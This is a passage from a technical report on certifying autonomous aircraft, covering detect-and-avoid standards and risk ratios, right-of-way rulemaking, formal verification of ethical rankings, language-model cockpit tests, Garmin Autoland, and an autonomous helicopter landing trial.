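Two aircraft approaching head-on at a closing speed of 300 knots (about 506 ft per second) stop being well clear when they are about 18,600 ft apart, because modified tau then reaches 35 seconds. Under DO-365, the alert that calls for avoiding action should come on average at least 55 seconds before the aircraft lose well clear, and it is late if it comes less than 20 seconds before. At 300 knots, the average alert must therefore come when the aircraft are at least about 46,400 ft (7.6 nautical miles) apart, and the latest acceptable one when they are about 28,700 ft (4.7 nautical miles) apart. The sensor must detect the other aircraft from even further away.

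Few small drones could carry a sensor with that range. Their standard is F3442, from the standards body ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers smaller unmanned aircraft that encounter manned ones in low- and medium-risk airspace, typically below about 1,200 ft. F3442 has traditionally defined well clear as a fixed cylinder, 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically, with no time component. A delivery drone at 30 m/s and a light aeroplane at 100 knots, flying towards each other, would close those 2,000 ft in seven and a half seconds.

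### The risk ratio

Aircraft can lose well clear without an accident, but collisions are too rare to compare systems by. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, American investigators had attributed only five drone cases since 2006 to a collision with a manned aircraft. Engineers therefore simulate encounters and count near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the chance that a near collision is also an actual collision at less than one in ten. The risk ratio is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it.

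Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 encounters in which neither aircraft reacts, and 2,000 of them end in a near collision. They then run the same encounters with the system switched on. This time 310 of the 2,000 near collisions still happen. The system also causes 50 new ones, by turning the drone into the path of aircraft that would have missed it. The risk ratio is

(310 + 50) / 2,000 = 0.18.

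With this many near collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.16 to 0.20. If the engineers had simulated only 1,000 encounters, they would have had about 20 near collisions, and the interval would have run from almost zero to about 0.35.

The 2020 edition of F3442 allowed a ratio of up to 0.30 against manned aircraft without ADS-B, a transmitter that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite position, height and speed. The limit was 0.18 against aircraft with ADS-B, so the system in the example would be a borderline case. SORA uses the same measure, with limits of 0.66 in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d. According to sUAS News' *ED-271A Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for Detect and Avoid* (2024), the European standard for larger aircraft under instrument rules, ED-271A, follows ICAO's risk ratios and also limits how often the system may fail to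 keep aircraft well clear.

A risk ratio depends on which encounters are used to calculate it. A system that does well against aeroplanes flying straight may do badly against helicopters that turn and climb, and a manufacturer could improve its ratio by simulating more easy encounters. The certifier should ask where the encounters came from and whether they resemble the traffic on the proposed route. The ratio also doesn't account for how often encounters happen, so a drone with the same ratio in both places will have more near collisions beside a busy heliport than over a forest.

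### How well pilots see other aircraft

A limit of 0.30 lets almost a third of near collisions happen, but pilots also often fail to see other aircraft. In flight tests that John Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 1991, pilots who had no warning of the other aircraft saw it in 36 of 64 encounters, at a median distance of about one nautical mile. At a closing speed of 300 knots, that leaves about 12 seconds before the aircraft meet. If two pilots each independently miss the other's aircraft 44% of the time, both will miss in about 19% of encounters.

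*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reaches a similar result by simulation. When two manned aircraft meet, it estimates that pilots looking out achieve a risk ratio between 0.004 and 0.24, depending on the conditions. All of these are better than the 0.30 limit for drones. But a near collision with a small drone is less likely to end in contact. After allowing for size, the paper concludes that drones meeting the limit would be at least as safe as pilots who see and avoid each other.

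That conclusion is too strong. The paper estimates that 0.01% to 0.6% of encounters between manned aircraft that would otherwise be near collisions end in a collision. The estimate for a drone at the 0.30 limit is within that range, so the drone would do better than pilots in poor conditions for seeing and worse than pilots in good ones. This matters because the paper suggests that ASTM could relax its limits, and ASTM lists the paper among the research to consider in its next revision.

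Pilots are much worse at seeing small drones than at seeing aeroplanes. AOPA (2025), the association of American private pilots, cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled manned aircraft flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. The chance of a pilot detecting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. The drone therefore has to do most of the avoiding, since the other pilot will often not see it.

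### From sensor to manoeuvre

A detect and avoid system works only if four steps all succeed. A sensor detects another aircraft, a tracker predicts its path, an alerting program assesses whether it is a threat, and the autopilot or a remote pilot makes the manoeuvre. If each step worked 95% of the time and failed independently of the others, the system would work only 81% of the time. Its risk ratio could be no lower than 0.19, even if it never caused a near collision. To meet a limit of 0.30, the steps would have to work more than 91% of the time on average.

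Engineers test the sensor by flying real aircraft towards it and recording the distance at which it detects them. The range a manufacturer advertises may exceed the useful range. Camera systems usually include a classifier to distinguish aircraft from birds, and an aircraft may have to come closer before the classifier can identify it reliably. In *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), a checklist for applicants, the FAA therefore asks for the detection range with any classifier in place.

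To test the tracker, engineers compare its estimates with the true path recorded by a satellite receiver on the other aircraft. Small errors in direction matter at long range. At a range of 46,400 ft, a five-degree error in the direction of relative motion shifts the predicted miss distance by about 4,000 ft, enough to make a collision course look almost well clear.

The alerting program is the easiest part to test in bulk because engineers can run it through many thousands of simulated encounters. They look for late and missing alerts, and for unnecessary ones, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* warns can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. They also count reversals, where the system tells an aircraft to climb and then to descend.

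The manoeuvre needs flight tests as well as simulation. Any delay in starting it uses up distance, about 500 ft at 300 knots for each second that a remote pilot takes to respond. The FAA's checklist covers whether the remote pilot can monitor an automated manoeuvre and take over, and what happens if the radio link fails when the pilot was supposed to start the manoeuvre.

The checklist also includes the minimum distance at which the system must detect another aircraft to avoid it safely. For the delivery drone and the light aeroplane, suppose the tracker needs 5 seconds, the alerting program 2 and the manoeuvre 15. The two aircraft close about 5,900 ft in those 22 seconds. Adding the 2,000 ft of the well-clear cylinder gives 7,900 ft, or 1.3 nautical miles. If flight tests show that the camera detects light aeroplanes at only one nautical mile, better avoidance software won't make up the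 shortfall.

Testing the parts of a detect-and-avoid system separately can miss problems that arise when they work together. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out test methods and data for showing that a system meets F3442. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) simulates aircraft that keep responding to each other's manoeuvres, with the avoidance program running at least every two seconds. It measures separation, extra fuel use and the share of scenarios in which an aircraft hasn't reached its destination after 1,000 seconds. The last measure helps identify systems that avoid other aircraft but cause so much delay that the battery runs out before arrival.

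### ACAS X

Much of the current work on the alert and the manoeuvre is part of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems developed with FAA funding to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu for larger unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small drones. Unlike TCAS, ACAS Xu can also command turns. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) attributes this difference to the smaller size and slower speeds of unmanned aircraft.

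TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, they instead assign a penalty to each bad outcome, with a very high one for a near collision and much smaller ones for a needless alert or a reversal. A computer then calculates the expected total penalty of each possible action, for each combination of positions, speeds and current advice, and stores the results in large tables. In flight, the system looks up its situation and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

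This makes the system hard to verify with methods that suit a program made of explicit plans. No entry in the table corresponds to "turn right when head-on", and the reasons for a particular manoeuvre are spread over millions of calculations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated encounters.

Some formal proof is still possible. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, worked out the situations in which each instruction to climb or descend is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot responds within set limits. When they compared their results with the table in a development version of the system, they found cases where the system's advice could lead to a near collision. This is a sensible use of proof, because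 it identifies entries that engineers should look at again without having to explain the table.

The method depends on good information about the other aircraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), which presents a camera-based system for small drones, notes that most existing avoidance programs need special sensors that are hard to fit on a small aircraft. FAA officials told GAO that adapting the technology for drones flying beyond the pilot's sight was still at an early stage.

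### Aircraft that broadcast no position

Most drone operators with FAA waivers to fly beyond the pilot's sight detect other aircraft with ADS-B receivers. The receivers are light, give speed as well as position, and can pick up an aircraft several miles away, but they can't detect one that isn't transmitting.

Many aircraft at low altitude don't broadcast their positions by ADS-B. American rules require it mainly in busy or high airspace, so crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without it. Gliders, balloons and ultralights may have no electrical system to power it, and some military and police flights switch it off. Even when a transmitter is working, a hill may block its signal, and someone can jam or fake the satellite signals it relies on. Drones can't solve the problem by broadcasting their own positions by ADS-B, because the FAA generally prohibits it, partly for fear that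 so many transmitters would swamp the frequency.

The alternatives all have drawbacks, according to the companies, associations and agencies, about two dozen in all, that GAO heard from. Cameras confuse birds with aircraft and may not work well in cloud. Microphones pick up wind and road traffic. Ground radar works day and night, but may have a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups prefer a combination of ADS-B and one of these sensors. A drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous. This is true, but it matters less if the sensor prevents enough collisions.

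GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants all airspace users to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of this system working by about 2035, but it had not said who would develop the technology for drones or by when. Its timeline for detect and avoid ran to 2030 but had no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA set roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

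### Who should give way

Under Part 107, a small drone must give way to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would change this for drones flying beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA lists the exceptions in which manned aircraft would keep priority, and AOPA describes a separate rule for "shielded areas", which are close to infrastructure such as power lines.

| Manned aircraft | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
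|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, in Class B or C airspace, around busier airports | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, over the most densely populated category of area | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Silent, anywhere else | Drone gives way | **Manned aircraft gives way** |
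| In a shielded area | Drone gives way | **Manned aircraft gives way** |

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. On 28 January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. It asked, among other things, whether cheaper alternatives to ADS-B already existed, how soon they could reach the market, and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working.

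Ambrose writes in *Rulemaking Watch* that many drone operators backed the change because it would reduce their need for expensive sensors. The Small UAV Coalition wanted manned aircraft below 500 ft to lose priority unless they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance would require every manned aircraft below 500 ft to broadcast, and would have drones yield to manned aircraft that do. The FAA had considered such a requirement but decided against proposing it because of the cost.

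Operators disagree about whether drones should have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The proposal would require this in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Wing, a delivery company, told the FAA that these requirements "are not supported by evidence" and would add weight and cost, as AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* (2026) reports. Amazon Prime Air wants every Part 108 drone to have detect and avoid, because broadcasting equipment will sometimes fail even when properly installed.

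Private pilots want to keep the principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way. AOPA points out that many drones can stop and hover, which an aeroplane can't. It also wants drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position in all airspace, since crop dusters, seaplanes and ultralights mostly fly outside Class B and C, and it thinks the drone industry, as the newcomer, should bear the cost. Balloonists and paraglider pilots told the FAA that they often can't carry broadcasting equipment and can't avoid a drone at short notice.

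The pilots have the better argument on safety. Pilots can't give way to a drone they haven't seen, and the Embry-Riddle figures suggest that they usually wouldn't see it. The drone may also have no sensor that can detect the silent aircraft. In that case neither would avoid the other, and their safety would depend on there being few aircraft in the area. AOPA disputes that there are so few. The FAA seemed to recognise part of the problem when it told GAO that an advisory committee's similar recommendation took too little account of low-flying aircraft that might be unable to give way.

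The operators' case is stronger on cost. The disagreement would matter much less if almost all low-flying aircraft carried a cheap transmitter. Ryan reports that AOPA asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal before finalising the rule. Ambrose expects the final rule to restore priority to manned aircraft, at least in low airspace that they share with drones.

### Evidence that expires with the rule

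A manufacturer who is designing a drone now has to choose which right-of-way rule its software will follow. In the notation of temporal logic, the rule for small drones today is roughly:

□ ( B aircraftNear → ◇≤d B givingWay )

Whenever the program believes that another aircraft is near, it must believe within d seconds that it is giving way. Under the proposed rule, this requirement would apply only if the other aircraft was broadcasting or one of the other exceptions held.

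Suppose the manufacturer proves that its program obeys the proposed rule and lets the drone hold its course when a silent aircraft approaches over farmland. If the final rule gives priority back to the manned aircraft, the proof will still be mathematically correct, but the drone will break the law. A program that always gives way would satisfy both versions of the rule, but its risk ratio could still change, because the original simulations may have assumed that the manned aircraft would hold its course. If the rule instead requires the manned aircraft's pilot to give way, and the pilot sees the drone, both aircraft may turn, possibly towards each other, so the engineers would have to simulate the encounters again.

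The new conditions also depend on facts that the drone may be unable to determine. If its receiver picks up no signal, there may be no aircraft, an aircraft that isn't transmitting, a hill in the way or a broken receiver. The proposal appears to leave a gap here too. An aeroplane without a transmitter that is landing at a country airstrip would have right of way over the drone, but the requirement to detect such aircraft wouldn't apply there.

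Some of this evidence is quick to replace. Model checking a revised formula may take only hours if the program is small. But if the final rule requires drones everywhere to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, a drone that relies on ADS-B will need a new sensor, new flight tests and a new risk ratio. The certifier should record which version of the rules each property, threshold and set of encounters came from, so that it is clear which evidence to redo when a rule changes.

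## Assessing decisions in emergencies and unforeseen situations

Engineers can score a detect and avoid system because they know in advance that it should keep away from other aircraft. In some emergencies nobody has worked out beforehand what the aircraft should do, and in others the right action breaks a rule. Authorities expect a pilot to handle both kinds, and this is probably the hardest of the pilot's duties to certify in software.

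### Failures with and without a procedure

For a certifier, a failure is foreseen if somebody wrote down before the flight how to recognise it and respond to it. Lost link, low fuel and the failure of one engine usually qualify. The manufacturer can program the procedure, and the certifier can check it much like a traffic rule, by proof or by triggering the fault in a test. For example, if the US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, loses its link, it flies to a preplanned point and lands there without evaluating the ground, according to Costello, Jewell and Xu in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*.

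Other failures have no procedure, or have one for each part of the problem but none for the whole. An aircraft with 50 foreseen faults has 1,225 possible pairs of faults and 19,600 possible sets of three. A manufacturer could simulate all of these, but could not grade the results until someone had decided the right response to each.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst and threw debris into the left wing and belly. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the debris damaged about 650 wires, and most of the affected systems were impaired by wiring damage rather than a direct hit. World of Aviation lists some of the alerts that followed: an overheating engine, two other engines in a degraded mode, low hydraulic pressure, failed electrical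 systems, inoperative wing slats and reduced flight-control protections.

The A380's warning display shows a procedure for each fault it detects. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through these procedures, and landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed. The final accident report, the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes what they did in enough detail for a reader to list what software would have had to infer.

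| What the crew faced | What they did | What software would have had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two bangs, a slight yaw, then alerts from many systems | Held altitude and heading, reduced thrust by hand, shut down the engine | One event may have damaged many systems, including the sensors that report on them |
| No confirmation that the engine's fire extinguishers had discharged | Tried each one twice, then moved on | Either the extinguisher or the signal may have failed |
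| A controllable aircraft with plenty of fuel | Circled near the airport and kept reviewing that decision | There is time to think, but it could run out |
| No clear picture of the damage | Sent a pilot into the cabin to look | Some important facts may have no alert |
| A series of fuel alerts | Declined to transfer any more fuel | The procedure may assume that the fuel system is intact |
| Too many failures for an easy landing calculation | Worked out that the runway was long enough, then tested the handling at each stage of the approach | Normal performance figures no longer apply |
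| After landing, leaking fuel, brakes at 900°C and an engine that would not stop | Kept the passengers aboard while firefighters laid foam, then used stairs on the undamaged side | An immediate evacuation may be more dangerous than waiting |

The pilot who went into the cabin learned of the fuel leak partly by luck. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed it out on the entertainment system, which was showing the view from the tail camera.

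The fuel transfer is the hardest item for software to handle. The crew chose not to continue the transfer, although it had not visibly failed, because they doubted an assumption behind it. A program that followed every procedure perfectly would have kept moving fuel through a system that might have been leaking.

Software could have sorted the alerts in seconds, and the existing autopilot flew the aircraft for most of the emergency. The crew was also unusually large, with five pilots in the cockpit because one captain was training to assess other pilots and another was supervising him. Nobody knows how well an ordinary crew would have done, so a requirement to match this crew would be stricter than one to match airline pilots in general.

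Aviation authorities had foreseen that an engine might burst, and had published a model of the likely damage for manufacturers to design against. The ATSB found that the damage to this aircraft exceeded what the model predicted. Rolls-Royce later added software that shuts the engine down before the disc can spin too fast. Aviation normally deals with unforeseen failures in this way. Investigators explain the failure and engineers then write a procedure or change the design, but this doesn't help the first aircraft to have the failure.

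### Ranking the possible outcomes

A designer can give software priorities for situations that have no procedure. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that a program makes the most ethical choice available "to the best of its beliefs". They had developed the method for unmanned aircraft in an earlier paper. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, extend the Gwendolen language for rational agents into a new one called Ethan, which works as follows:

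1. The program follows its ordinary plans. The researchers assume that these are ethical and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air.
2. If it has no plan, or has tried one that doesn't seem to be working, it asks a separate planner for alternatives.
3. The planner labels each alternative with the bad outcomes that it risks.
4. The program ranks the alternatives by their labels and carries out the least bad.

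It compares the worst outcome of each plan first. If two plans tie, it compares how many outcomes of that rank each one risks, and then moves down to the next rank. One of the researchers' examples is an aircraft that is low on fuel and has no safe landing site. A higher number means a worse outcome:

| Landing site | Outcomes risked |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500 ft rule (2), damage to itself (1) |
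| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the 500 ft rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500 ft rule (2) |

The program rules out the field with people because its 5 is the worst outcome in the table. The other two sites each have a worst outcome of 4, but the power lines also have a 3, so the program chooses the road.

The proof concerned a different emergency. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the unmanned aircraft turns right as the rules require, but the other pilot keeps coming. The planner offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. For each bad outcome c, the researchers checked a property of roughly this form:

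□ ( B risks(c) → B othersAsBad(c) )

Whenever the program believes that its chosen plan risks an outcome c, it also believes that every untried plan risks something at least as bad. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. Checking each property took less than 26 seconds and 54 states.

These properties are slightly weaker than the ranking. Once the left turn has failed, both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft, but the emergency landing also risks hitting objects on the ground. The program correctly returns to base, but choosing the landing would have satisfied the same properties, because they only compare the worst risks. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of this kind could show that the program always picks the best option.

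A ranking can also contain a mistake. In a third example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it should turn left into the runway lights to avoid both a person and a manned aircraft. The text of the paper ranks the outcomes sensibly, but the program listing reverses the numbers, making damage to the unmanned aircraft the worst outcome and a collision with the manned one the least bad. An aircraft that used those numbers would continue straight into the manned aircraft. This is presumably a printing error, but the same mistake in real software would cause an aircraft to choose the worst outcome even though it followed its ranking correctly.

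### Crossing a geofence to avoid people

In the geofence example, a crashing aircraft must cross its boundary to avoid coming down among people. The example shows how a ranking can help and where it fails. Suppose the designers rank harm to people as 3 and crossing the boundary as 1. The program then crosses the boundary, as a competent pilot would, because staying inside risks the higher-ranked harm.

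Now suppose there may be a hiker beyond the boundary, so the planner labels both plans "may harm people". Both plans now score a 3, and crossing the boundary adds a 1, so the program stays inside and comes down in the crowd. This happens because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan risks an outcome, not how likely or serious that outcome is.

A designer could replace the labels with estimates of expected casualties, as SORA does for whole operations. This would fix the problem in the example, but the aircraft would need usable estimates within seconds, possibly with damaged sensors. Somebody would also have to decide how small a reduction in risk to people justifies breaking the law.

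The method has other assumptions that a certifier should check:

- The program consults the ranking only after its ordinary plans have run out. If these include a forced landing inside the boundary, it will attempt that without considering the alternative. On the Qantas flight, it would have started another fuel transfer if that was the listed procedure.
- The labels must be right. The researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each example. A real planner would have to predict what each plan would lead to in a damaged aircraft, which is most of what the Qantas crew had to work out.
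- The designers must know every context in advance, and the aircraft must be in only one at a time. The prototype uses phases of flight, such as taxiing and landing. If two contexts overlap, the program may have no way to compare an outcome ranked in one with an outcome ranked in the other.
- Each plan must include everything that a pilot would do. In the geofence example, the pilot also warns air traffic control, but the program will do so only if the planner includes the call.

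Asking the people affected to approve the ranking would make it more legitimate, but they may not foresee its consequences. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home programmed with a different ethical theory, the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. When fire broke out at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. The designers had given the lights a value of −1 for using electricity and people's safety a value of +10, and most people would probably have approved both values. But people needed the lights to find their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one, and the program ruled out the evacuation.

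Dennis and Fisher therefore want two kinds of check. The first verifies that the program follows its ethical rules. The second verifies that those rules produce the right answer in situations where people agree on what it is. For the unmanned aircraft, they checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for example, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The second kind of check would also catch a reversed ranking.

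Later research has changed how designers express the priorities. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, model actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and run a model checker on the result. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with adjustable priorities and an explanation of how it resolves each conflict. Both approaches would still need accurate predictions of what each action will do.

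Even so, an explicit ranking is useful because regulators and the public can debate it before an accident. The proof rules out one kind of failure and takes little effort with 54 states.

### Testing software like a candidate for a pilot's licence

In a flight test, an examiner might give a candidate an engine failure, a closed runway and a few other problems. These are a tiny sample of what can go wrong, but the examiner can infer a lot from them because the candidate is a person. Someone who handles an engine failure calmly probably understands why the steps of the emergency procedure are in that order, and will also notice smoke in the cabin without having been tested on it.

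Software may pass the same test as a human candidate but have nothing else in common with them. It may have learned the right response to the test's pattern of instrument readings, yet do something absurd when one reading is missing. Fisher and colleagues note more generally that testing can demonstrate good behaviour but never rule out bad behaviour, and that autonomous software can behave in a vast number of ways.

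Testing software on a larger sample of scenarios gives the certifier stronger evidence. If the software passes all 300 scenarios chosen at random from a collection, the certifier can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the scenarios in that collection. Software can take far more tests than any person, and if every copy is identical, the result applies to the whole fleet. But the result covers only the collection tested, so running more tests from it won't show how the software would handle an emergency that nobody has imagined.

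Tests of language models show that a single pass can be weak evidence of reliability. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models control of a simulated cockpit and 73 tasks based on the emergency procedures in the handbooks of two aircraft types. The best model completed 72.6% of the tasks without breaking a safety constraint. In most of the failures, the model achieved all the critical goals but left something else unfinished. Models also left out steps they had carried out in other runs of the same task. A program that completes a procedure nine times in ten has a 73% chance of passing three tests in a row, so a certifier would have to repeat each scenario many times.

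These emergencies were foreseen, and the correct answer was in a handbook. Newer models may well follow the handbook more reliably, but that would not show what they do when no handbook covers the situation. Some of the justifications in the models' outputs for contradicting the handbook also recurred across different models, so a second model used to check the first might miss the error.

Spoken or written answers are an even weaker test. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in conversations with pilots. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of them sound more like the human controller but didn't improve the scores for the quality of their answers. The paper concludes that models often "sound like controllers without making correct decisions". A program could therefore pass an oral exam, which works well for people, and still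 make dangerous decisions in flight.

A useful licence-style test would score what the aircraft does in scenarios that pilots and accident investigators have written and the developers have never seen. The scenarios should include missing and false sensor readings as well as equipment failures. Famous accidents make poor test cases for a language model, since its training data probably includes the investigators' reports. A scenario based on the Qantas flight would need enough changes that the original crew's decisions were no longer the right ones.

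The certifier can also reduce what needs testing by limiting what the software does. Fisher and colleagues point out that an autopilot used only at cruising altitude doesn't need the landing tests that a human pilot has to pass.

### Garmin Autoland

The best example of a limited function is Garmin's Autoland, which is already in service and lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. It is meant for emergencies like the one AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports, in which the pilot of a King Air died of a cardiac arrest during a 2024 flight and a passenger had to land the aircraft.

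With Autoland, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself after signs that the pilot is incapacitated. On one recent model, the Epic E1000 AX, passengers can activate it from several places in the cabin, according to Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*.
2. The system selects an airport, taking account of such things as runway length, weather and fuel.
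3. It tells the passengers what is happening and announces its intentions to air traffic control.
4. It flies to the airport, descends, and extends the flaps and landing gear.
5. It lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

Autoland was first certified in 2020 and is now in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Both the FAA and EASA have approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

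*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Autoland has only one recorded activation in a real emergency, and that it succeeded. In December 2025 a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system took over and landed it near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the operator, chose to leave the system in control. The flight showed that Autoland can complete a landing outside a test programme, but the pilots were watching and could have intervened. One success in one attempt is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the case for the system has to rest on its testing and analysis.

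Autoland was easier to certify than a replacement for the pilot because it is used only when the aircraft would otherwise crash. If one flight in 100,000 loses its only pilot and the system fails in one landing out of 100, its failures would lead to one accident in ten million flights, and it would save 99 of every 100 aircraft that needed it. A system that landed every flight with the same failure rate would have an accident on one flight in 100, which nobody would accept.

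A manufacturer might want to reuse such a system for lost link. If an unmanned cargo aircraft loses its link on one flight in 1,000, and the system still fails once in every 100 uses, there would be an accident every 100,000 flights. The certifier would need evidence that the same software was 100 times as reliable to keep the accident rate as low as in the system's original use.

Autoland also gets help from surveyed runways and from controllers, who move other traffic out of its way. It is designed for the loss of the pilot in an otherwise working aircraft, so it would not have had the information to manage the damage on the Qantas flight.

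### Landing a helicopter on unprepared ground

Costello and colleagues at the University of Maryland examined what happens when software has to choose an unprepared landing site. Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted a UH-1 with a decision program and a laser scanner for the US Navy's research office, so that the helicopter could deliver supplies to Marines in the field. A safety pilot was on board throughout. The researchers later used the flight data to assess whether the system would have passed the Navy's two normal stages of testing.

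| | Controlled tests | Field exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Landing areas | Arranged by the test team | Chosen by Marines |
| Standard | Contract requirements | Whether a qualified pilot would agree |
| Verdict | Pass | Unsuitable |

Navy and Marine helicopter pilots check six things before landing on unprepared ground: size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. The program covered all of these except elevation and power. It looked for an area well away from obstacles, with a slope below 3°, half the helicopter's limit. In the controlled tests, the team placed equipment cases on the ground as obstacles, and the program avoided them. When someone drove a golf cart into the landing area during an approach, the program broke off the landing and flew its escape route.

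The controlled tests also revealed a weakness that didn't count against the contract. The program stopped looking as soon as it found an acceptable spot, even if there was a better one nearby. It chose a spot too close to a road on one occasion and too close to people on the ground on another, and the safety pilot moved the helicopter both times.

The California desert was harder because it was full of shrubs. On the first flight there, the program found a valid spot in only two of four landing areas. On another flight, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is their standard practice, but the program treated the sandbags as obstacles and went elsewhere. Later, Marines needed water at a heavily vegetated site, and the program could not find anywhere to land. The safety pilot took over and landed by hand. A qualified pilot would have known that the helicopter's downwash would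 blow the tumbleweed away.

The system did better than a person could in one respect. It landed in a dust cloud so thick that the safety pilot considered it a full "brownout", in which the crew can't see the ground.

Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who decide when human pilots are fully qualified. The officers unanimously agreed that the system could not make a qualified pilot's decisions. None of its decisions would have been unsafe, but it failed because it refused to land where a pilot would have landed.

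The verdict is fair for this task, since Marines without water need a delivery, but its implications for autonomous aircraft in general are less clear. The system was a technology demonstration with deliberately wide safety margins, and one test pilot flew every flight. Engineers could raise the height at which an object counts as an obstacle and train the program to recognise sandbags and tumbleweed. These changes would solve the problems found in California, but not new ones at other sites.

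The safety record is also weaker than it looks. The aircraft made no unsafe decision in 79 autonomous landings, but the true rate of unsafe decisions could still be as high as about one in 26 landings, at 95% confidence. These were the easier landings, because the safety pilot took over at some of the difficult sites.

The Navy's way of trusting pilots would be hard to transfer to civil aviation. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval*, explain that American military authorities can formally accept the risk of software that falls short of the required development process, but civil certifiers cannot. Even if the software's judgement impressed them, they would still need evidence that it met the standard.

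Refusing to land is a safe choice only while the aircraft can go somewhere else. If the four-tonne cargo Caravan loses its engine over the same desert, it will come down within minutes whether or not the program has found a valid site. Its software must therefore compare sites that all fail the normal standard. It could use a ranking like the one in Ethan, preferring shrubs to boulders and boulders to people. The certifier would then have to find out how often the sensors misidentify these at gliding height and speed, and in poor light. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* addresses part of this problem by using simulation to develop an objective measure of when degraded sensors no longer provide enough information for a sound decision. An aircraft with an engine still running could use such a measure to decide when to climb away, but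 the gliding Caravan would have to choose a site with whatever information it had.

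## Deciding which duties a human keeps

A person on the ground could help choose where the gliding Caravan comes down, if the radio link works and that person understands the problem within a few minutes. A manufacturer that can't show its software handles emergencies may be tempted to leave them all to the person on the ground. The certifier then needs evidence about the person and the link as well as the software.

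### Three ways to divide the work

| | A remote pilot for each aircraft | One supervisor for several aircraft | Nobody able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties a person keeps | Revising the plan, talking to controllers, choosing between conflicting instructions, managing malfunctions, departing from rules | Approving diversions and departures from rules, helping with malfunctions that the software reports | Planning the flight and deciding whether it should leave |
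| What to show about the person | Skill, fitness and the time needed to take over | The same, with several aircraft needing help at once | Good judgement before take-off |
| What to show about the aircraft when the link fails | It can finish the flight alone from any point on the route | The same, for the whole group at once | It needs nothing from the ground that it can't do without |

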